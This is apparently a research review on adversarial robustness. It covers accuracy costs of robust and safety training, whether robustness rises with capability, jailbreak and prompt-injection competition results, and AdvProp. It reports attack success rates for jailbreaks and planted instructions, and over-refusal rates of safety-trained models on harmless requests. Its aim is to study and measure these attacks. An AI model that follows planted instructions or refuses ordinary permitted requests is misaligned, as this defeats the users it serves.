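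### The cost in image models

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, collects figures on what it calls the "robustness tax". Most are for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. DensePure, a leading defence with a mathematical guarantee in 2022, had about 84% clean accuracy. Ordinary models had reached that level in 2018, and the best had reached 91% by the time FAR.AI wrote. Another defence, DiffPure, had 74% clean accuracy and only 43% accuracy under attack. On a dataset of celebrity faces, it lowered clean accuracy from 99.4% to 94%.

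*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides a much larger comparison. Robustness papers usually report a robust model's clean accuracy but not an ordinary model's, so Bunzel looked up ordinary counterparts for 186 models on RobustBench. The table gives the average gaps in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The fourth column covers only the 90 models for which an ordinary network of exactly the same design had a published score.

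| Test and attack limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to same design | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 91.8% | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8 steps per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | −14.0 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 | −17.9 |

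The gap between robust and ordinary models of the same design is the better estimate of how much robust training lowers ordinary accuracy, because the best ordinary models also benefit from newer designs and sometimes from more data. The estimate is still rough, because the ordinary scores come from many sources with different training recipes, and some of the robust models had extra training images that their counterparts lacked, which could make the loss look smaller than it is. When Bunzel also allowed approximate matches between designs, a robust model beat its ordinary counterpart in only two cases, by about 0.4 points each.

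The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models on ImageNet has narrowed. Robust models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy on unaltered images, 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time. Those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, about 14 points below the best ordinary model at that point.

The best robust models on CIFAR-10 come closer still to ordinary accuracy. In April 2026 the leader on RobustBench had 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy, while the leaderboard's ordinary reference model had 94.8% and 0%. But the leader is a much larger network and trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. An ordinary network with the same advantages might well do better than 94.8%, so the gap on equal terms may be larger than 1.1 points. Two other entries beat the reference model on clean accuracy, with about 95.2%, and have 68% to 70% robust accuracy. Both combine a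 robust network with a second network, so they need more computation per image.

On CIFAR-100, the top entry had only 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy. One of the combined systems had 85.2% clean accuracy and 38.7% robust accuracy. The newest models on both lists date from 2024, so the 2026 standings mostly reflect two-year-old work.

Some of the remaining loss in accuracy may come from the tests themselves. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the leading CIFAR-10 model, reports a small study in which people agreed with the official label on only about 90% of attacked images, because the attack had changed the rest so much that the label no longer fitted. A model that learns to keep the old label on such images learns to ignore differences that matter, which could also reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. The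 same paper estimates that current methods would need about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations to match people on this test, which would take 25,000 high-end chips about 3,000 years.

### The cost of safety training in language models

For language models, the best measurements come from safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Safety training usually uses a fixed collection of examples, while adversarial training uses attacks that adapt to the model as it learns. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how much adversarial training would reduce ordinary accuracy.

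In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They trained one, s1.1-32B, for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. One version of the data, DirectRefusal, paired each request with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal, while the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. They then measured accuracy on three sets of mathematics and science questions, and the share of 1,000 harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

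DirectRefusal cut harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful requests. On another model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the science score by eight points without reducing harmful answers at all, so the loss of accuracy can't simply be a result of the model becoming safer.

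The source of the safety examples seems to explain part of the accuracy loss. The examples often come from a different model, and Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that imitating another model's style disrupted reasoning. They had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the examples in its own words before training it on them. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones lowered it to 48.7%. Rewriting also lowered the average safety score from 99.5% to 96.3%. With another dataset, STAR-1, rewriting raised accuracy only from 40.7% to 44.1%, recovering about a fifth of the loss, compared with about three quarters for DirectRefusal.

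Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to remove the loss during training itself. Their method trains on safety, mathematics and coding tasks together. At each step it works out $g_s$, the adjustment to the model that would most improve safety, and $g_r$, the one that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that would harm reasoning:

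$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is negative when the adjustments conflict. For example, if $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_s=(-1,2)$, the corrected safety adjustment is $(0,2)$, which still improves safety but no longer worsens reasoning. This holds exactly only for very small steps.

With this method, a 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge rose from 73.4% to 73.8%, while five competing methods left it between 64.4% and 72.6%. A 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. The model also received extra training in mathematics and coding, which may have offset some of the damage to accuracy. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test.

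Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Sun and colleagues measured this on requests that only look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Harmless requests refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 5% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59% |
| STAR-1 | 35% | 94% |
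| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97% |
| SAVeR², without harmless examples | 48% | 99% |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22% | 96% |

The version of SAVeR² that kept its reasoning scores refused nearly half of these requests. Adding harmless examples to its training more than halved that rate, but it was still over four times the original model's. The requests are chosen to be confusing, so refusals should be much less common in everyday use. Still, a developer who looked only at mathematics and coding scores would have missed the increase in refusals.

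### Why a costly model may still have reusable parts

These losses show that a robust model is often a poor substitute for an ordinary one, but developers could still reuse parts of the method used to train it. For example, the formula for the correction step in SAVeR² isn't specific to safety. If $g_s$ were the adjustment that best taught a model a new language, the same calculation would protect the model's reasoning while it learned. Researchers worked on this step because safety training weakened reasoning, and so they produced a tool that capabilities researchers could also use.

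Developers sometimes adopt a method even though it lowers performance on some tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Developers adopted it anyway because people preferred the answers of models trained with it.

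## Do robustness scores rise as models become more capable?

Some robustness scores rise steeply as models become more capable, while others barely change or fall. More capable models nearly always score higher on fixed collections of hard examples. Their resistance to people who keep looking for new attacks improves less reliably, and seems to depend more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is.

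Researchers measure the accuracy losses in robust models by comparing a protected model with a similar unprotected one, but they compare many models to test whether robustness improves by itself as developers build better ones. If it does, safety researchers have less reason to work on it.

### How Ren and colleagues compared models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether scores on dozens of safety tests rise as models become more capable. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety, which is easy to do when a safety test mostly measures capability.

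They collected the scores of 26 open chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The scores form a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate.

Next they turned each row into a single capability score, using a weighted sum of the 12 results. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, chooses the weights $w$ that spread the models out as much as possible:

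$$w=\arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\operatorname{Var}(Bw),\qquad \text{capability score of model } i=(Bw)_i$$

These weights are called the first principal component. One number can summarise 12 tests because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. The first principal component captured about 71% of the variation in the test scores. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen-1.5 model scored lowest, at −7.56.

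Finally, they ranked the models by capability, ranked them again by each safety test, and compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$, and there are $m$ models and no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the rank correlation is $\rho=1-12/60=0.8$, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%. The scale runs from −100% for reversed orders to 100% for identical ones. For comparison, two of their capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. They count anything below 40% as low.

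The capability score for image models is their accuracy on ImageNet. The table shows the robustness results, with signs set so that a positive number means more capable models were more robust. The last column replaces capability with the amount of computing used in training.

| Test | Contents | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reading questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
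| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, rewordings and other alterations | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions with stronger alterations | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that an AI model wrote | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks that a computer search produced | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% | not reported |
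| Gradient attacks on ImageNet | Small changes computed against each model | −41.8% | not reported |

### Fixed examples and fresh attacks

Ren and colleagues explain the split mainly by whether the hard examples are fixed in advance. ANLI was designed to defeat leading models of the time, such as BERT-Large and RoBERTa. Later models have different weaknesses, so for them ANLI is mostly a set of difficult reading questions, and models that read better get more of them right. On AdvGLUE, scores on the ordinary versions of the questions had a correlation of 61.7% with capability, close to the 65.5% for the altered versions, so the alterations hardly changed which models did well.

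A gradient attack computes new changes to the input for whichever model is being tested, so a better model faces an attack on its own weaknesses. Tailoring an attack to its target can greatly raise its success rate. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 recent defences for language models. Attack success rates against most of them were originally reported as near zero, but attackers who adapted to the defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

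This explanation doesn't fit the jailbreak results, because all three jailbreak sets are also fixed and reuse attacks made for other models. The better explanation may be that a model needs no skill to pass. Even a very weak model can refuse a request for weapon instructions, and if it tries to help but writes nonsense, that probably counts as a failed attack too. The same study supports this explanation, because scores on undisguised harmful requests also correlated negatively with capability, at −18.2% in chat models and −65.5% in base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. The negative correlations for jailbreaks may therefore be a poor measure of how well models resist attack.

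The result for gradient attacks has a different problem. Of the 64 image models listed for this test, 52 come from four network designs, trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Stronger adversarial training makes a network more robust but less accurate, so such a sample tends to show a negative correlation. That correlation is weak evidence about what happens as image models improve.

Clean and robust accuracy can both rise when researchers scale up the network and its training together. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvXL, a project that ran adversarial training with about five billion examples on a network of about a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). The network reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4 steps per pixel. That robust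 accuracy was more than ten points above earlier results. Models of different sizes with the same adversarial training might well show a positive correlation between clean and robust accuracy.

### Is "corner case versus average case" a dubious argument?

Ren and colleagues list three arguments for working on adversarial robustness and three against, and they call all six "dubious". The first argument in favour is the distinction between corner cases and average cases, which they illustrate with a person who becomes more resistant to toxins without becoming noticeably more intelligent. One of the opposing arguments is that a superintelligent AI would not fall for simple tricks, so the problem will solve itself. Hendrycks, who wrote these lists, had relied on expert judgement in 2022 to rate how far robustness work feeds capabilities. The lists show that there are plausible arguments on both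 sides and that only measurement can settle the matter.

In these data, the word "adversarial" is a poor guide to a test's correlation with capability. Among the eight tests, correlations are low for the jailbreaks and the gradient attacks, but not for ANLI, AdvGLUE and ImageNet-A. AdvGLUE++ is just above the 40% line.

Some measures that average over ordinary questions also have low correlations with capabilities. The correlation was 20.1% for one measure of calibration error and −66.8% for a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

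But these correlations do little to undermine the distinction, because ANLI's questions are no longer the most damaging inputs for a modern model. Only the gradient attacks clearly measure worst-case robustness, and that sample is too lopsided to support a conclusion. The correlations also show only whether more capable models are more robust, whereas the point of the poison analogy is that gaining resistance doesn't make someone cleverer. It would therefore be fairer to call the distinction untested than dubious.

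### What the correlations leave open

None of these correlations shows whether developers could reuse robustness research to improve capabilities. For example, we can't tell from ANLI's 81.5% correlation whether training on its questions makes a model better in general.

The GCG figure of −28.4% is uncertain because it comes from only 26 models. Its 95% confidence interval, by the usual approximation, runs from about −61% to +13%, so the true relationship could be absent or slightly positive. The interval for ANLI is about 62% to 92%, so that relationship is clearly positive. Both intervals are too narrow, because the approximation assumes the models are independent and eight of the 26 are Qwen-1.5 models of different sizes.

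The models are also old, dating from 2023 and early 2024, before developers began to release reasoning models. Ren and colleagues advise repeating the measurements as training methods change. They argue that if a new method let robustness improve with scale, researchers could move on to other problems.

The choice of score can greatly change the result. On the same models and questions, the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. A researcher could therefore report that calibration is almost the same as capability or only weakly related to it.

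Attack success rates also have weaknesses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks that their designers defined in advance. In 79%, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, which ignores how serious each failure is and how often it would occur in use. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of harm.

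Yu and colleagues propose correcting for frequency by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, these two categories made up about 0.05% and 5.9% of requests. The formula therefore gives roughly one unrefused self-harm request in every 90,000 requests and one unrefused sexual request in every 110. These expected frequencies differ by a factor of about 800, although the refusal rates differ by 13 percentage points. Sexual content would be the larger problem if ranked by frequency alone, but a single bad answer about self-harm may do far more damage. A robustness score that counts all failures equally doesn't reflect these differences in frequency and harm, and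 neither does a correlation based on it.

### Larger models

Researchers can test the effect of size more directly by comparing models built in the same way. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using ten Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several sizes of Qwen2.5. They trained the models on simple classification tasks, such as recognising spam or telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and then attacked them. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly before the attack, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not count against it. AdvGLUE does not exclude those mistakes, which helps explain why its scores follow capability so closely.

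Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, nearly every attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model, while fewer than 20% succeeded against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

Larger Qwen2.5 chat models resisted attacks on their refusals more consistently than smaller ones. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training those models had already received. They attacked only requests that a model had initially refused, and they compared models within one family, which may explain why their result looks opposite to the negative jailbreak correlations.

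Adversarial training improved robustness much more, and more reliably, than increasing model size did. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on unattacked examples usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image models. But the tasks were easy and the training mixed in ordinary examples, so this is weak evidence that adversarial training helps in general.

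Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computing to reach a given level of robustness. At every size, an attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's computing by less than doubling their own. This advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, the defender would eventually have the advantage. Larger models were also more robust when the attacker inserted text at a slightly different place from the one used in training, but training did not reliably protect models of any size when the attacker put the text at the start of the prompt.

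Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computing an attacker needs, using three sizes of Qwen2.5 and up to ten queries per harmful request. Of their three attacks, the table shows the ones that needed the most and the least computing, in trillions of arithmetic operations per request.

| Parameters | Expensive attack: success | Expensive attack: computing to reach 50% success | Cheap attack: success | Cheap attack: computing to reach 50% success |
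|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 20 | 99% | 8 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 174 | 98% | 13 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 400 | 94% | 23 |

The more compute-intensive attack took 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. But the largest model has 14 times as many parameters and takes correspondingly more compute to run, so most of the increase comes from the compute needed for each query. Model size would make little difference to an attacker using the less compute-intensive method.

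Training made a bigger difference than size here as well. Ehghaghi and colleagues followed one model with 8 billion parameters through its training stages. The low-effort attack succeeded 50% of the time after the model had learned from example answers, 67% after training on preferences between answers, and 90% after further training on tasks with checkable results. The later stages removed most of the protection the first had provided.

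### More time to reason

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, without changing the model. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this makes two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for the study's tasks.

On tasks with a clear right answer, more reasoning usually lowered the success rate of attacks, in many cases towards zero. In one task, the model had to answer a question using a website that contained planted instructions, and with enough reasoning it ignored them in most settings. Forty human attackers needed an average of 11 attempts per success against o1-preview at its lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at its highest, although the three levels in between were all close to 16.

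This is good evidence that a capability technique can improve robustness, because the same extra reasoning also improves ordinary answers. The gain was much less clear for requests to misuse the model. An automated attacker kept finding wordings that made a harmful request look acceptable, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to vague rules, which can leave it unclear whether an answer breaks the policy even after more reasoning.

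*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 12 smaller open models. With its reasoning limited to 100 tokens (words or parts of words), Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, it ignored them about 75% of the time. On harmful requests, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

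Whether more reasoning helps depends on the threat model. The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that an attacker could read the reasoning and counted harmful text there as a failure. A small risk per token adds up over a long chain of reasoning, just as a small risk per step adds up over an agent's job. If each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the chance for the whole chain is about 1% with 100 tokens and about 80% with 16,000. In their tests, one model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

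The benefit of extra reasoning may also depend on how robust the model was to begin with. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes a model that reads both images and text and gained little robustness from extra reasoning. After the researchers made the part that processes images more robust, extra reasoning helped significantly. In this case, reasoning seems to add to robustness work rather than replace it.

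### Public attack competitions

The best recent evidence on adaptive attacks comes from competitions in which people try to break AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

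More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable on average, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities, but attacks succeeded against them at very different rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, without a matching gain in robustness. Extra reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly helped o3-mini. Zaremba and colleagues had found a stronger effect in their more controlled tests.

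A later competition tested 13 models on indirect prompt injection alone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success only if it also left no sign of itself in the agent's reply to the user.

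Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so attackers tended to succeed less often against more capable models. With so few models, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 30% of the time. Even if the correlation is real, capability would account for only about a tenth of the variation in success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini.

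The pattern was clearer among models from one developer, where attack success fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because participants chose which models to attack and most models ran with reasoning switched off.

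They also collected 2,679 successful attacks and retried them on every model. The results show how misleading a fixed set of attacks can be. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A test made only from those attacks would have given Opus a perfect score, even though participants had broken it in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attacks that had broken Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. The collected attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this may overstate Gemini 3 Pro's robustness because it wasn't in the competition and nobody had yet searched for its own weaknesses.

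Adaptive attacks still work on newer systems. *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026) found that leading models and defences remained vulnerable to prompt injection by an attacking model that learns from its attempts.

Trends across recent releases have also become harder to interpret because developers now train for robustness and capability together. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI generated prompt injection attacks and included them in the training of GPT-5.6, alongside a wide range of capability and safety tasks. The model became more resistant to such attacks as training went on. OpenAI had used attacks from earlier versions of the attack-generating system since GPT-5.2. A chart of these models would show capability and robustness rising together, but the rise in robustness would come at least partly from training aimed directly at it.

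## Can adversarial training be used to raise ordinary accuracy?

Adversarial training can raise ordinary accuracy, but only if researchers change how they use it. They have done this in image recognition and language tasks, and have adapted a related method to choose training data. Most of the gains are small, and some of the methods use several times as much computing as ordinary training. The best-documented method for images also seems to leave models with almost no resistance to attack.

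In each of these cases, researchers took an idea from worst-case work, tried to use it to improve typical performance, and compared the result with ordinary training. This tests reuse directly, which the correlations across models can't do.

### How AdvProp works

The best-known case is AdvProp, short for "adversarial propagation". Xie, Tan and colleagues at Google and Johns Hopkins University introduced it in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019). They first asked why training on attacked images makes a network worse at ordinary ones. When they trained EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized image network, only on attacked images, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training.

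The researchers suspected that the network was learning useful things about attacked images rather than ordinary ones. To check, they trained on attacked images first and finished with ordinary ones. B3's accuracy recovered to 81.5%. The larger EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8%, 0.3 points higher than with ordinary training. So B7 had learned something from the attacked images that also helped with ordinary ones, although the final stage may have overwritten part of it.

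Training on both kinds of image at once should avoid the overwriting. The formula adds the ordinary loss to the loss under attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Other researchers had already tried such mixtures on ImageNet and still lost clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues blamed batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks.

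Each layer of a network turns an image into a set of numbers called features, and batch normalisation puts every feature on a common scale before the next layer uses it. During training, the network handles images in small batches. For each feature, the normalisation layer computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the batch and replaces the value $x$ with

$$\hat{x}=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

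The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ along with its other parameters. After training, the layer uses running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the network can classify a single image.

A mixed batch can distort this calculation. Suppose a feature averages 2 on ordinary images and 6 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. If an ordinary image has a value of 3, the layer turns it into −0.45, as if it were below average for ordinary images. In a batch of only ordinary images, the result would be +1.

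AdvProp gives every normalisation layer a second, auxiliary version that handles only attacked images. The rest of the network is shared. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of ordinary images.
2. Attack the current network, using the auxiliary normalisation layers, to make an altered copy of each image.
3. Run the ordinary images through the network with the main normalisation layers and compute the loss.
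4. Run the altered copies through the same network with the auxiliary layers and compute the loss.
5. Add the two losses and adjust the network to reduce the total.

The auxiliary layers add only 0.5% to the number of parameters in B7 during training. The developer discards them afterwards, so the finished network takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

### How much accuracy AdvProp adds

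Xie and colleagues compared three ways of training ResNets, an older, widely used family of image networks. The table shows clean accuracy on ImageNet after ordinary training, and how many percentage points higher or lower it was with each of the other two methods.

| Network | Ordinary training | Mixed images, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 | +0.4 |
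| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | −1.8 | +0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 | +0.8 |

AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%, and that of the larger B8 from 84.8% to 85.5%. The B8 result was a record at the time for training without extra data, and it beat a network with more than nine times as many parameters that had also been trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

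However, separate normalisation explains only a little of B7's gain. Mixed training with shared normalisation had already raised B7 to 85.1%. Xie and colleagues think this worked because they used a stronger network and much weaker attacks than earlier researchers, with changes of up to 4 brightness steps per pixel instead of 16. Separate normalisation mattered more on difficult photographs. On ImageNet-A, B7 scored 37.7% with ordinary training, 40.4% with shared normalisation and 44.7% with AdvProp.

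The best attack strength for AdvProp depends on the size of the network. The smallest network, B0, reached 77.6% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by 1 step. With 4 steps it reached 77.1%, below the 77.3% it got from ordinary training. B7's accuracy rose with attack strength, from 85.0% with 1 step to 85.2% with 4 and 85.3% with 6. AdvProp's users therefore choose the attack that most improves a particular network's accuracy, whereas a defender has to prepare for whatever a real attacker might do.

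Used this way, an attack is a form of data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of images, such as rotated or cropped ones. AdvProp is therefore an alternative to altering images in ways that take less compute. B7 reached 84.0% accuracy with a basic training recipe. AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of ordinary alterations, added 0.5 points to that, AdvProp added 0.9, and the two together added 1.2. On B0, AutoAugment added 0.5 points, and AdvProp with 4-step attacks added only 0.3.

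### What the change of aim gave up

Xie and colleagues did not report how well any AdvProp network resists attack, but they tested their networks on photographs with blur, noise and similar damage, on ImageNet-A, and on images with altered textures. AdvProp improved results on all three by more than it did on ordinary ImageNet. For B7, an error score for damaged photographs fell from 59.4 to 52.9, and accuracy on the retextured images rose from 21.8% to 26.6%. The difficulty in these tests is accidental, since nobody searched for changes that would fool the particular network being tested.

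In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with the same two sets of normalisation layers and attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8 steps. They then measured how it performed under attack with each set in turn. AutoAttack in the table is a stronger collection of attacks.

| Normalisation layers in use | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 10-step attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
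|---|---|---|---|
| Main (the set AdvProp keeps) | 94.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Auxiliary (the set AdvProp discards) | 82.8% | 51.3% | 46.2% |

The two rows describe the same network with different normalisation layers. A developer who keeps the main set of layers gets high accuracy and almost no protection. AdvProp's networks were larger and trained on ImageNet, so their figures would differ. But a network that uses the main set can clearly be fooled, even though half of its training consisted of attacks. Cihang Xie, who led the work on AdvProp, also used the two-set design in a separate project with Alan Yuille, where they kept the auxiliary layers because the aim was robustness.

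Zhang and colleagues also dispute the explanation for AdvProp's success. When they shared the mean and standard deviation between attacked and ordinary images but kept separate values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the network still had 94.7% clean accuracy. The reverse arrangement gave only 89.2%. They also found that the two kinds of image differ less inside the network than earlier measurements suggested. They think the network is learning two tasks, accuracy and robustness, and needs some separate settings for each. If they are right, the distorted averages in the example above are a minor problem, and learning the robustness task improves the shared part of the network. The developer then discards the part that made the network robust.

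A company that adopts AdvProp therefore gets a more accurate network without the protection for which researchers invented adversarial training.

### What the extra accuracy costs

An attack takes a lot of computing, because each of its steps requires a pass through the whole network and back. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, give a simple formula. For a dataset of $N$ images and an attack of $K$ steps, one round of training costs about

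$$N+KN+N=(K+2)N$$

AdvProp trains on the ordinary images, makes attacked copies of them and trains on those copies too. With the usual five attack steps, this takes seven times as much computation as ordinary training.

In their own tests on ResNet-50, AdvProp raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0% but took seven times as much computing as ordinary training. When they shortened AdvProp's training so that it took no more computing than ordinary training, accuracy fell to 66.8%. Using a one-step attack raised accuracy to 77.5% with three times the computing of ordinary training. A developer could instead use that much computing to train ResNet-152, which needs roughly three times as much per image as ResNet-50 and reached 78.3% with ordinary training. The larger network would take more computing to run afterwards, so AdvProp would still appeal to someone who needed a small one.

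Fast AdvProp removes the extra computation that AdvProp needs. It attacks only a fifth of the images, takes one step per attack and reuses the calculation behind that step to train the network. To offset the extra computation that remains, it makes 87 passes through the data instead of 105. With this method, ResNet-50 reached 76.5%, a gain of 0.3 points, or about 150 more correct answers on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. ResNet-152 also gained 0.3 points, and ResNet-101 gained nothing. In object detection, where a network locates things in a picture, the method had no effect on ordinary images and helped by 1.4 points on damaged ones. When AdvProp is limited to the same amount of computation as ordinary training, little of its gain in ordinary accuracy remains.

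Results were better on vision transformers, a newer type of image network. *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (Herrmann et al., 2021), also from Google, let the attacker make large changes to broad patches of an image and small changes to single pixels. This raised a medium-sized transformer's ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points, but the method also needs extra passes through the network to compute each attack.

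### Unlabelled images and text

Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2015, reuses the idea for images that nobody has labelled. An ordinary attack raises the loss, which depends on the correct answer. Miyato and colleagues instead look for the small change $r$ that most alters the model's own answer, and train the model to alter it less:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+r)\big)$$

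Here $f_\theta$ and $D$ mean the same as in TRADES. The formula uses no labels, so the penalty can be applied to unlabelled pictures. It pushes a model that has learned from a few labelled cats to give the same answer throughout the region around each unlabelled picture, which tends to move the model's decision boundaries into the gaps between categories.

The gain can be large when labels are scarce. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver et al., 2018) compared several semi-supervised methods. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, ordinary training had an error rate of about 20%. Virtual adversarial training, which also used the unlabelled images, reduced it to about 14%, the best result of any single method tested. Two years later, Google's FixMatch reached about 4% by using better ordinary alterations of the images, such as cropping and recolouring.

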